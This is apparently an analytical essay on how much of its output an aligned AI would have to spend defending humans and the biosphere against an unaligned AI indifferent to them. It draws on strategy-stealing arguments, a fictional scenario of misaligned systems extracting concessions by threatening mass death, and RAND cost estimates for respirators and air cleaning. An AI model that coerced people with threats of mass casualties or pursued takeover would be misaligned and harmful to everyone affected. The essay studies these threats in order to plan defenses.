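# The cost of defending humans and the biosphere against attacks that do not harm machines

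## Why keeping humans alive is a liability in conflict with an unaligned AI

An unaligned AI pursues goals that do not include human welfare, while an aligned AI acts for the humans it serves. Most AI safety research is about how to build aligned systems. A smaller literature covers what would happen if both kinds existed at once and competed for control of the world's resources. One worry in that literature is that the aligned side would start at a disadvantage because it has to protect people and its opponent does not.

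In a hypothetical conflict between two equally capable AI systems, A and B, each has the same number of chips, factories, power stations and robots. A serves the world's eight billion people, while B pursues a goal in which people play no part. If B released a pathogen, people would die but the machines on both sides would keep running. A could not retaliate in kind because B has no people to infect. A therefore has to divert part of its output to protecting people's lungs, crops, drinking water, air and climate everywhere at once, while B can use that share of its output for more factories or weapons.

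To judge how much this diversion matters, one first needs a view of how the contest would go without it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The usual baseline comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide themselves into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good as the AI at acquiring influence. Since all hundred competitors are equal, each should expect to end up with 1% of the influence, which gives humans 99% in total.

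The argument works only if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equally effective counterpart. This premise is called the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. Humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence they gain must also be flexible enough for them to decide later what to use it for.

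The assumption looks reasonable when the AIs are only accumulating resources. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable line of business, an aligned AI can enter the same business and pay the profits into a different account.

The symmetry argument is older than Christiano's post, and it has a proof. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* describes a game in which every player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a fixed total of one. The game is symmetric, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proves that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows how its opponents will play, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation.

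In the proof, the coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and any leftover players act arbitrarily. Each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution the opposition uses. Counting the opposition, k groups of equal size now follow the same strategy, so in a symmetric game they must have equal expected shares. The opposition's expected share is therefore at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's figures.

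The 99 groups do not have to coordinate, so a small faction gains nothing in this game by being more tightly organized than a large one. But the guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half the total. Taylor also had a reservation about the copying step, because the best way to gain resources depends on one's current position, and it is not obvious how to adapt an opponent's plan for someone in a different position.

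Human vulnerability is a difference of position in just this sense, and a large one.

### Human fragility

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may fail to build capable aligned AI at all. The fourth, which he calls human fragility, applies even if they succeed. An AI that cares only about making paperclips (the standard example of a goal that gives no weight to people) could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague, or by destroying the ecosystems that humans rely on.

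Neither condition of Taylor's theorem holds here. The game is no longer symmetric, because the effect of an action now depends on who takes it. If one of the 99 human groups copied the AI and released its own plague, the dead would all come from the 99 groups. The total is also not fixed, because when people die, their side loses something that no other player gains.

An attacker may be able to gain from threatening an attack without carrying it out. Christiano's seventh failure concerns bargaining. In his example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless the two camps split it evenly. The 99% cannot make the same threat, because they would be threatening what they want to keep. Christiano took no firm view on how serious this problem is, though he could imagine it being "a big deal".

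The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set mostly in 2027, describes how such a threat leads to a settlement. An aligned AI called Elara-3, working for the United States, faces two misaligned systems that have accumulated conventional and biological weapons. The misaligned systems would probably lose an all-out war, but they demand more than their strength would justify because they know that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than gamble on winning everything. Elara-3 agrees to a settlement in which humans keep Earth and its side gets a quarter of the rest of the universe, with the other three quarters going to the misaligned systems.

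Those fractions were chosen for a story and have no value as estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, commenting on the scenario, thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have followed. The scenario is still instructive because the misaligned systems' leverage came partly from the number of people they could kill. A population that was hard to kill would have given them less leverage. Humans can respond to their vulnerability with protection or concessions, and if protection turned out to be cheap, large concessions would make little sense.

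An aligned AI would care so much whether people survive partly because people prefer to be alive, and a system acting for them adopts that preference. A second reason, which Christiano regards as the fundamental long-term problem, is that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only while the human exists.

A paperclip-maximizing AI holds a complete description of its goal in its own memory and can store copies in many places. An aligned AI's instructions refer to a person outside the machine. They can be short because that person supplies the rest by answering questions, changing their mind and objecting when something goes wrong. If the person dies, only a full written account of what they would have wanted could take their place, and nobody has such an account because people are still working out what they want. An aligned AI that won the war but failed to keep humans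 alive would therefore control everything without being able to find out what they would have wanted it to do.

These two answers imply very different defense costs. A few thousand people in sealed shelters might meet the need for a living source of instructions. But all eight billion people want to stay alive, and a defense that honors that preference has to protect every one of them. Storing some humans for later revival would be an even more extreme way to meet the need for instructions.

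Instead of physically attacking the person an AI serves, an opponent could try to change what that person wants. Christiano treats manipulation as a separate failure and suspects it may be harder to cope with, since people might accept physical isolation from something dangerous more readily than being cut off from one another. Manipulation also requires very different defenses from the air filters and grain stores that protect against physical attack.

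### How far the assumption still holds

Christiano noted that the asymmetry could also favor humans, because machines depend on complex infrastructure of their own, and that a large majority can often stop a minority without copying its strategy. He did not conclude that humans are bound to lose, and he judged that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". He expected people's short-term wishes, including the wish to stay alive, to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he was not confident about this.

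Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, disputed that default in the comments on Christiano's post. Dai argued that human users make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands its user's goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. The problem would be especially serious if unaligned AIs were there to exploit the mistakes. Dai thought it unjustified to treat success as the normal case without a detailed account of how an AI that defers to its user in this way could still copy an unaligned AI's strategies. Christiano replied that he expected an aligned AI to respect broad wishes, such as a request to acquire flexible influence that the user could later use for any purpose, rather than an instruction to start a car company.

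Dai's objection is about judgment and would apply even if humans were indestructible. The dispute over fragility depends on how much of the human side's output is needed to protect people, which neither of them estimated. If it is 2%, "good enough" is a fair description of the approximation, but at 80% the approximation is poor, and a human side that began with only a modest lead could lose it.

### What needs protection, and from what

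The work of keeping people alive divides into three parts that call for different engineering.

The most direct part of defending humans is keeping pathogens out of their bodies. The cost rises with the number of people, since everyone breathes and most people spend their days in rooms with others. Food and water also need protection, because people who escaped infection could still starve if something killed their crops and livestock. The composition of the air, the temperature, and the amount of sunlight reaching the ground must be defended too, and this can't be done person by person because everyone shares one atmosphere.

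These three categories overlap. A pathogen that multiplied and persisted outdoors would reach bodies through the environment, and a change in the climate would do much of its damage by reducing harvests. Together the three cover people and the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the air, water and soil they depend on.

Strength in one domain does not make up for weakness in another. In its commentary on the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls a domain offense-dominant if causing harm in it is easier than preventing harm, and observes that a misaligned AI can concentrate on whichever critical domain is offense-dominant. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether defensive AI could hold off unaligned systems, describes the same difficulty as a "many-to-one" problem: the defender has to secure many vulnerabilities, while the attacker needs to succeed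 against only one. The essay adds that offense has often won historically for this reason. This broad generalization does not establish the offense-defense balance in any particular domain, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. That ratio could differ greatly between defending against a virus and defending against a change in the atmosphere.

A machine economy that grew as fast as it could might also kill people without attacking them, by heating the planet, polluting the air or covering farmland. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes these deaths from those caused by an AI that actively wants to kill people. It argues that if an AI had taken full control, industrial expansion would cause human extinction unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive. It also argues that sparing them would require an extremely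 small sacrifice, because doing so would probably slow the expansion only a little.

Redwood's reasoning applies only partly to an undecided conflict, because a small delay matters more to an AI still in a race than to one that has already won. During the conflict, an unaligned AI might reject even a restraint that would slow it only slightly, or might see damage to the human habitat as a benefit. If an aligned AI built as many factories as its rival, they would add to the same heat and pollution. To protect humans, it would have to build more slowly or more cleanly than an opponent indifferent to the damage.

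Defenders also need different defenses against the two kinds of harm. A deliberate attacker can look for gaps, adapt to the defenses it finds and try to go unnoticed. Industrial damage grows with the industry that causes it and is hard to hide, so defenders have more warning, but it may affect the whole planet and be slow to reverse.

Protection has standing costs and triggered costs. A standing cost recurs every year whether or not an attack comes, such as the wages of people who test samples for unfamiliar diseases or the upkeep of a stockpile. An opponent can impose this cost merely by being capable of attacking. A triggered cost begins only once somebody detects an attack, as when factories drop their normal work to make a vaccine. Triggered costs can be far larger than standing costs in the year they occur, but a defender avoids them if no attack comes. Many defenses involve both. For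 example, a factory can switch to vaccines in an emergency only if somebody has paid to keep the equipment ready.

The defense burden is the share of the human side's output that goes to protecting people and the biosphere from attack. Christiano calculates the effect of a similar burden when discussing the other things humans spend money on. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources puts everything into gaining influence, and the humans with 99% put in only a tenth of what they have, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. The result is the same whether the humans spend the other nine tenths on holidays or on protection such as air filters. The same burden would reduce system A's share of influence by more, because A and B began as equals. A defense burden of one tenth would leave A with about 47% of the influence, and a burden of nine tenths would leave it with about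 9%.

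## Whether biology favors the attacker or the defender

Much of system A's defense burden would come from disease, and biosecurity specialists often say that attacking with disease is cheaper than defending against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that concludes offense currently has the advantage and suggests that AI may increase it. A few writers think defense would win in the long run. The two camps disagree partly because they have different defenses in mind, and the costs of those defenses grow in different ways.

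### Five asymmetries

In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organization, identify five broad differences between attacking with biology and defending against it. Four favor the attacker, according to summaries in Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) and Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*.

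Speed favors the attacker because a contagious pathogen spreads on its own once released, whereas people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. If infections doubled every three days, a 30-day delay would allow ten doublings, enough to turn a thousand cases into a million. Money spent after an attack therefore buys much less protection than money spent before it, which gives defenders a reason to keep paying for stockpiles and idle factories even when there is no attack.

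The attacker also spends far less than the defender. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for over $1 billion. A researcher later recreated a related animal virus for about $100,000, a ratio of defensive to offensive spending of about 10,000 to 1. Even if a real attack cost ten times as much to prepare, the ratio would still be 1,000 to 1.

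That ratio alone is a poor measure of the defense burden, which is a share of the defender's output. The vaccine cost roughly $3 per American, or about a hundredth of one percent of the country's annual output at the time. A rich defender can spend far more than the attacker and still bear only a small burden. The burden becomes large if the attacker can repeat the attack with different pathogens. At the same prices, a thousand pathogens would cost an attacker $100 million, and a vaccine stockpile against each would cost the United States $1 trillion.

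RAND's third asymmetry is the number of possible threats. More than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans, not counting any that someone might engineer. An attacker needs only one and can choose the time and place, so a defender who relies on specific medicines has to pay for medicines against each pathogen and keep them available everywhere.

Attackers can also try again after a failed experiment or a foiled plot, but a defender who lets through a single pandemic pathogen may face a global catastrophe. A defense that stops 99% of attempts has only about a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to stop 99.99% of attempts. If each layer of defense stops 90% of what reaches it, and the layers fail independently, the defender needs four layers instead of two. This roughly doubles the cost, which is bearable, but layers that share a weakness would not provide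 the extra reliability however much the defender spent.

The defender's one advantage is better access to tools and knowledge. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better laboratories than terrorists do, and they can work in the open. This lowers the cost of defense because defenders can use equipment and expertise that society already pays for. Turner warns that the advantage could erode as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more widely available.

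Moulange concludes that software for designing new proteins favors the attacker, even though it helps about as much with a drug as with something harmful. The harmful product can spread by itself and costs less to make, and its maker can keep trying. Equal progress on both sides therefore leaves the attacker further ahead, so defenders need tools that help them in particular. Moulange's example is microbial forensics, which traces a biological sample to the laboratory it came from.

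### The case for defense

Carl Shulman argues in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) that these advantages are temporary. Shulman extrapolates from existing technologies that work against any pathogen. The price of reading genetic material has fallen very quickly. If it keeps falling, hospitals, airports and eventually individual buildings could check continuously for unfamiliar organisms. Frequent testing would show who was infected, and isolating those people would reduce how many others each of them infects. An outbreak shrinks once that number falls below one on average. In the Italian town of Vò in 2020, testing of the whole population found 3% infected. The figure fell to 0.3% ten days later and then to zero.

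Where testing and isolation were not enough, physical barriers and sterilization would keep the pathogen away from people, and robots would do the jobs that must be done on site. Eventually, people would contain any new outbreak immediately, natural or deliberate, at a price societies could easily afford.

Protecting people from biological attack could be very expensive with today's technology. Shulman considers an extreme version in which people live and work in buildings as well protected as the highest grade of biological laboratory. Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot, comparable to a home in San Francisco, and mass production might cut the cost severalfold. Shulman guesses that some rich countries could manage the conversion with current technology and years of warning, but only by mobilizing as they did in the Second World War and spending most of their output on it.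 A burden of more than half its output would leave system A, which began level with its rival, with less than a third of the influence. Defense can thus be "dominant" in the sense that it works, and still lose the contest because of its cost. Shulman expects AI and robotics to make societies so much richer that the same protection would take a small share of output, but that would be little help in a conflict that starts before then.

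Snyder-Beattie distinguishes two senses in which biology might favor the attacker. Attack might be cheaper than defense, as it is with smallpox, or it might succeed however much the defender spends, as was true of nuclear missiles before missile defense. Snyder-Beattie accepts that biology favors the attacker on cost but denies that defense is futile, because every pathogen has to physically enter a human body before it can do harm. A filter that stops small particles will stop even a new virus. Heat and ultraviolet light also damage microbes of every kind, since anything so small is easy to break.

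Suppose one person is in a box and both attacker and defender can put whatever they like into it. The attacker will probably win. But if ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker reaches only the first, the defender can wall off the other nine. Snyder-Beattie thinks the second case is closer to reality because people are spread out and it is hard to deliver anything physical to all of them. The second case also weakens RAND's point about failure, because one successful infection need not become a pandemic where barriers are in place.

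A barrier must cover the right routes. A comment on *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, an essay advocating general defenses, reports one specialist's worry about "pandemic Maginot lines", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Clean indoor air would not stop an infection carried in food. But the routes into a body are few and well known, unlike the possible pathogens, so a defender can list them. The essay also favors defenses that work without anyone's cooperation, such as air filters built into a room, because people forget masks or wear them badly.

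### Paying per pathogen or per person

The asymmetries RAND describes are most damaging to a defender who prepares a separate medicine for each threat, because the cost grows with the number of threats. The cost of a general barrier grows with the number of people it protects, so a new pathogen raises that cost only if it can get through the barrier.

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose one medicine costs $1 billion to develop and $5 per person to manufacture, while a general barrier costs $100 per person. For eight billion people, each stockpiled medicine would cost $41 billion, and the barrier would cost $800 billion.

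| Pathogens prepared for | Medicines developed and stockpiled | Medicines developed only | General barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41 billion | $1 billion | $800 billion |
| 20 | $820 billion | $20 billion | $800 billion |
| 1,500 | $61.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $800 billion |

Stockpiling medicines is cheaper than the barrier only when the stockpiles cover 19 or fewer pathogens. Stockpiles for all 1,500 known pathogens would cost about half of the world's annual output and would not cover new ones. A defender could save most of that money by developing all the medicines but manufacturing only the one it turned out to need, which would cost another $40 billion. Including manufacturing, this approach costs as much as the barrier at 760 pathogens, but it leaves the population unprotected while factories make the medicine.

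The result depends heavily on the price of the barrier. If a pathogen persisted outdoors and protection cost $10,000 per person, the barrier would cost $80 trillion, more than the 1,500 stockpiles. Medicines could also become more general. A single vaccine against a whole family of viruses would replace many entries on the list.

In practice a defender would want both barriers and medicines, and having barriers can reduce the cost of medicines. Snyder-Beattie presents barriers as a way to buy time for medicines, since people would not want to live behind filters indefinitely. If the barriers hold for long enough, the defender has to make medicines only for the pathogens an attacker releases, rather than for all 1,500 possible threats. In the illustration, three separate attacks would bring the total to $923 billion, with $800 billion spent on the barrier in advance and $123 billion on three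 medicines as they became necessary.

### When both sides have superhuman researchers

RAND's list describes human attackers and defenders. In the contest between systems A and B, each side would have an AI that does research better than any person, which would not affect all five asymmetries in the same way.

Superhuman research would help a defender most with the slow early steps of making a medicine. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked as intended in 2022, and about half did in 2025. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, expects such tools to produce cures before they produce harms. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, which favors barriers, concedes that no law of physics prevents people from developing and deploying a vaccine within a day. The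 doses would still have to be manufactured and given to eight billion people. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up offense more than defense because physical infrastructure does not improve as fast as computing. A defender with robots could build the factories in advance, and the difference in speed would then mainly mean an ongoing cost to maintain them.

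Greater ability saves the attacker, B, little money. A pathogen that costs $100,000 or $1 million is already a negligible expense for a system that owns factories and power stations, so making it cheaper frees almost nothing for B to spend elsewhere. But the defender, A, spends largely on things that better engineering and automated labor can make cheaper, including barriers, which are one of its largest expenses.

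A growing number of threats would favor the attacker. Kaelber thinks that current AI tools cannot invent entirely new viruses, and that a defender's best preparation is therefore the ability to counter known ones. That advice suits the near term, but it would be unsafe against a superhuman attacker, which might create new threats faster than anyone could list them.

It is disputed whether an equally able defender could keep up by inspecting biological designs. Snyder-Beattie argues that checking whether something is dangerous ought to be easier than creating it, just as checking the answer to a puzzle is usually easier than finding it. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) finds the opposite in existing systems, where AI can generate designs at scale but the ability to verify them lags far behind. The paper concludes that defenders should concentrate on responding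 to a threat faster than it can spread.

The puzzle analogy is weaker than it looks because people can check a puzzle's answer against fixed rules, but may need laboratory experiments to learn what an unfamiliar organism does in a body. However, the paper's evidence concerns present tools, and a superhuman defender might predict biology well enough to skip most of these experiments. A barrier helps in either case because it does not depend on recognizing the pathogen.

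A more capable attacker would waste fewer attempts and find gaps more easily, so the defender would have to be even more reliable. The defender could use the same ability to find the gaps first. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models how the balance shifts as both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on undiscovered software flaws, growing investment helps the attacker while levels are low, because the attacker can exploit points that the defender has covered thinly. At high levels, further growth helps the defender, who in the invasion case eventually has enough troops to cover the whole border.

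Garfinkel and Dafoe did not model disease, but their argument may carry over to it. People and routes of infection are finite in number, so a defender with enough money could in principle protect every person and block every route. The number of possible pathogens has no practical limit, so a defender who counters them one at a time may never reach the level of spending at which growth starts to help defense.

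The defender's one advantage, access to tools and knowledge, largely disappears when the two sides are equally matched. System B has its own laboratories and does not have to hide from its own police. Kaelber observes that even with AI, an attacker cannot manufacture viruses without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. This would restrain an unaligned AI that was still small or had to operate through human suppliers. In Christiano's example, where humans hold 99% of resources, the defender's advantage could remain large, but it would shrink as the unaligned side acquired its own industry.

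### Institutions that find and stop threats

All of this assumes the defender waits for the attack. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the blog The Course Correct, argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks have put too much faith in defensive technology and too little in political institutions that build alliances, investigate dangers and neutralize them.

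The essay's main complaint is that there is no single offense-defense balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, what each side wants and which side attacks. In one example, country X would have to spend three times as much to invade country Y as Y would spend on defense, while Y could invade X for a sixth of what X's defense would cost. The product of these two ratios is one half, and a product below one means that both countries have reason to strike first, even though one of the invasions is expensive. The cost of protecting human bodies is likewise only half of the contest between A and B. If A could disable B's laboratories cheaply, it might do that instead of filtering the air of every home.

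The essay also describes how defenses can make an attack more likely. In its example, a country fortifies its borders against one neighbor while another neighbor secretly holds a stock of contagious weapons. The second neighbor had held back for fear that the disease would spread to its own people, and the fortifications remove that fear. This is a serious concern among human states, but it matters little for an unaligned AI, which has no population to infect.

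Fear of infection may explain why biological attacks have remained rare despite being cheap. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* relies on a similar restraint. It argues that limiting what a well-resourced state can build may be impossible, and that the better policy is to ensure that states lose by pursuing biological weapons and gain little from owning them. This assumes that states generally have political, economic and military aims that a global plague would damage. An unaligned AI might not have such aims, so a defender would have to find other ways to deter it.

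Institutions are attractive because the cost of inspection grows with the number of laboratories and organizations that could mount an attack, which is far smaller than the number of people to protect. But their historical record is poor. Scharfman and Strahle note that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program as it signed the treaty and ran it for two more decades, with tens of thousands of scientists. The convention has no means of inspection or enforcement, though, so a well-funded inspectorate with those powers might do better.

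The practical disagreement is smaller than the essay's tone suggests. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and said that it took most of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity budget. Barriers are for when prevention fails, but they may also help prevention succeed, because an attacker gains less from a weapon that would kill few people. Snyder-Beattie thinks this could also make biological weapons less appealing to a future AI system. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a later RAND report that likewise treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

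An attacker discouraged from using disease might choose another weapon. A commenter on *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* raised this possibility. The author was not very worried, reasoning that deterrence works best on groups with few resources, and that biology is probably the most dangerous weapon such groups can use. An unaligned AI with an industrial base would have more choices. If defenders made human lungs hard to reach, the AI could attack crops, water or the atmosphere instead.

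## Respirators and clean air against diseases that pass between people

The earlier illustration assumed that a general barrier would cost $100 per person. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, RAND, 2025) calculates what a real barrier would have to achieve and what the equipment would cost the United States. It covers three kinds of pathogen that would defeat existing defenses. The one relevant to respirators and clean air is the "fast" scenario, in which a lethal airborne disease spreads between people faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

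### A disease that outruns the vaccine

Patel and colleagues assume a nearly worst-case pathogen and a nearly best-case response. The disease kills everyone who catches it. The authorities recognize the danger at the first death, and from then on only vital workers meet anyone outside their household. Vital workers are the people who must work outside the home to keep power, water, food and medicine available. A vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days after the first death, an official US goal that Patel and colleagues call ambitious.

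Even this response would be too slow. Infections double every 3.43 days in the scenario, as they did in China's Hubei province after the lockdowns of January 2020. An outbreak that began with one case would infect half of the 16 million vital workers that Patel and colleagues count in the United States after about 23 doublings, or 79 days. If it began with 1,000 infected workers, it would need ten fewer doublings and take about 45 days.

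The calculation stops at half because Patel and colleagues aim to keep more than half of vital workers from being incapacitated, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Since the disease always kills, a defense that met this target could still let nearly eight million of these workers die. That might be enough to keep a country running, but an aligned AI acting for those workers would aim for a much stricter standard.

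### How much protection a room needs

Patel and colleagues model a workplace as a room of well-mixed air to estimate how much protection workers need. Infectious people add pathogens to the air, and air cleaning removes them.

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 200, one particle in 200 gets through. If the respirator also filters exhaled air, it has an outward protection factor too, which measures how much it reduces what an infectious wearer releases. Pathogens therefore enter the room at this rate:

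pathogens added per hour = infectious people × pathogens each breathes out per hour ÷ outward factor

The rate of air cleaning is measured in equivalent air changes per hour, which express any method of cleaning as full replacements of the room's air. Because clean air mixes with dirty air, one change per hour removes about 63% of the pathogens in an hour, and three remove about 95%. The more pathogens the air contains, the more each air change removes:

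pathogens removed per hour = pathogens in the room × air changes per hour

The number in the room settles where the two rates are equal:

pathogens in the room = infectious people × pathogens each breathes out per hour ÷ (outward factor × air changes per hour)

Dividing by the room's volume gives the concentration in the air. Multiplying that by the volume of air a worker breathes, and dividing by the inward protection factor of the worker's own respirator, gives the number of pathogens inhaled. For this to stay at or below one infectious dose:

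inward factor × outward factor × air changes per hour ≥ infectious people per cubic meter × air breathed per hour × hours of exposure × pathogens breathed out per hour ÷ infectious dose

Patel and colleagues fill in the right-hand side with extreme values from known diseases. They assume that each infectious person breathes out 10,000 live pathogens an hour, roughly what the most infectious measles patients emit. They also assume that a single pathogen is enough to infect, as is usually the case with Q fever, and that the pathogens do not die in the air. The worker might be an emergency responder who breathes one cubic meter of air an hour and spends 100 hours in spaces with one infectious person for every ten cubic meters. Multiplying 0.1 infectious people per cubic meter by 1 cubic meter an hour and by 100 hours gives 10, and multiplying that by 10,000 pathogens an hour gives the requirement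 of 100,000 per hour. A hospital worker who spent ten times as long in spaces a tenth as crowded would need the same protection.

The proposed equipment is the elastomeric half-mask respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask that covers the nose and mouth and takes replaceable filters. In US government tests, some models had an average inward factor of 200. Many release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, but Patel and colleagues assume that a version without the valve would also have an outward factor of 200. If everyone wears one, the two factors multiply to 40,000, and 2.5 air changes per hour supply the rest:

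200 × 200 × 2.5 = 100,000 per hour

Respirators provide nearly all the protection here. Without them, the room would need 100,000 air changes per hour, which no building could provide. If the respirators filtered only inhaled air, it would need 500. If their protection factors rose from 200 to 316 for both inhaled and exhaled air, letting through 0.3% of particles instead of 0.5%, one air change per hour would be enough.

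The requirement of 100,000 is a rough guide. It limits the most exposed workers to an average of one infectious dose each over the whole outbreak. If doses reach these workers at random, about 63% of them would still inhale at least one, and lowering that share to 1% would take about 100 times as much protection. But most workers would meet far fewer infectious people than the emergency responder does, and Patel and colleagues are not confident that any pathogen could combine all the traits they assume.

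### The price of the equipment

Sixteen million respirators at $50 each would cost $800 million. For air cleaning, Patel and colleagues assume each vital worker has 100 square meters of floor under a three-meter ceiling, or 4.8 billion cubic meters in total. Changing that air 2.5 times an hour would require cleaning 12 billion cubic meters an hour. A homemade unit built from a fan and filters cleans about 1,200 cubic meters an hour, so the country would need 10 million units, which would cost $1 billion at $100 each.

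The total of $1.8 billion is about 0.006% of a year's US output. For this estimate, Patel and colleagues doubled the usual price of a respirator because they assumed manufacturers would have to expand quickly to deliver within a year. They expect the total to fall to $900 million if the government buys over three to five years instead.

These figures cover only the purchase, not storage, replacement of expired stock, or electricity to run the air filters. Respirator filters typically keep for two to five years and facepieces for five to ten. Upkeep need not be expensive, though. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, puts the cost to employers at around $3 per worker per year, or about $48 million for 16 million workers.

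Disposable masks are cheaper to buy than reusable respirators but would cost more in a long emergency. According to the same memo, the US national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022, which would give 50 million workers one a day for less than 11 days. Supplying those workers for 130 days would take 6.5 billion masks, at about $1 each. An equivalent supply of reusable respirators would need about 1.5% of the warehouse space.

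Snyder-Beattie compares the main types of equipment by protection, price and cost per day over six months of use:

| Equipment | Price per unit | Cost per person per day | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5 to 10 cents | 5 to 10 cents | Under 10 |
| Disposable N95 | 50 cents to $1 | 25 to 50 cents | 10 to 100 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | $20 to $80 | 10 to 50 cents | 100 to over 1,000 |
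| Powered respirator, with a fan that blows filtered air to the wearer | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 | About 10,000 |
| Full suit with its own air supply | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 | About 1 million |

Over six months, the half-mask costs no more per day than the N95 and protects about ten times as well. The next step up protects much better still but costs at least ten times as much per day. Full suits matter mainly when the outdoor environment is infectious.

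In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that the price of a half-mask could be cut to $10, partly by using food-grade silicone instead of medical-grade. This would save money overall only if the masks still protected well. Snyder-Beattie estimates that this kind of mask reduces exposure by a factor of about 100, or 10,000 when everyone wears one, and thinks this would stop even measles. In Patel and colleagues' more pessimistic calculation, if everyone wore masks with a factor of 100, air cleaning would have to supply ten air changes per hour instead of 2.5. The country would save $640 million on masks but spend another $3 billion on air filters.

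### Who counts as a vital worker

Patel and colleagues based their figure of 16 million on a 2007 estimate by a federal advisory council, which counted about 17 million critical workers, including 12 million in its most critical group. They scaled up both numbers for growth in the labor force and averaged them. Snyder-Beattie cites studies that put the number between 12 and 45 million, and the Federation of American Scientists memo uses about 50 million.

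The counts differ because people define "vital" differently. The council ranked workers by importance, and Patel and colleagues' average leaves out some of the workers in the council's lower groups. The figure of 50 million covers essential workers much more broadly, including those who provide food, healthcare and public safety. The right number also depends on how long the emergency lasts. A power station can run for a week without the people who make its spare parts, but perhaps not for 130 days.

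Choosing the larger number would add little to the cost of defense. At Patel and colleagues' prices, protecting 50 million workers and their workplaces would cost about $5.6 billion, or 0.02% of a year's output. Leaving out workers who turned out to be necessary could cost far more. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) also recommends a large federal stockpile for essential workers and routine use of reusable respirators in healthcare, which would give manufacturers steady orders between emergencies.

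Automation could reduce the number of workers who need protection. Patel and colleagues suggest studying whether machines could take over critical functions so that fewer people have to work in person. An aligned AI with many robots might eventually run the power stations and water plants while everyone stayed at home. This would lower the cost of protecting vital workers, but people at home would still need protection.

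### A respirator for everyone

A stockpile for vital workers leaves most people without respirators. In the United States, about 324 million people would depend on staying at home and having food delivered. An AI that serves all eight billion people would have good reason to give everyone a respirator, and the cost would still be small compared with world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| People covered | Price each | Purchase | Per year if they last 20 years | Per year if they last 5 years |
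|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion vital workers | $10 | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 billion vital workers | $50 | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 8 billion people | $10 | $80 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| 8 billion people | $50 | $400 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |

The figure of one billion workers is a round guess from the 80,000 Hours interview. Applying the proportion from the broad US count to the world's population gives a similar number, about 1.2 billion. The 20-year lifetime also comes from Snyder-Beattie, who said that current testing supports it but that more tests would be useful. Five years is closer to the shelf life of today's filters, but replacing whole respirators that often would be wasteful because the facepieces last longer. Even so, the most expensive case in the table comes to about 0.07% of world output.

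Keeping people at home would cost much more than equipping them. A lockdown that halved US output for 130 days would cost the country over $5 trillion, roughly 3,000 times the cost of Patel and colleagues' equipment. Respirators for all 340 million Americans would cost $17 billion at $50 each. If they prevented 1% of the lost output, they would pay for themselves three times over. The lost output is a triggered cost, though, and it would be smaller if robots did most of the work.

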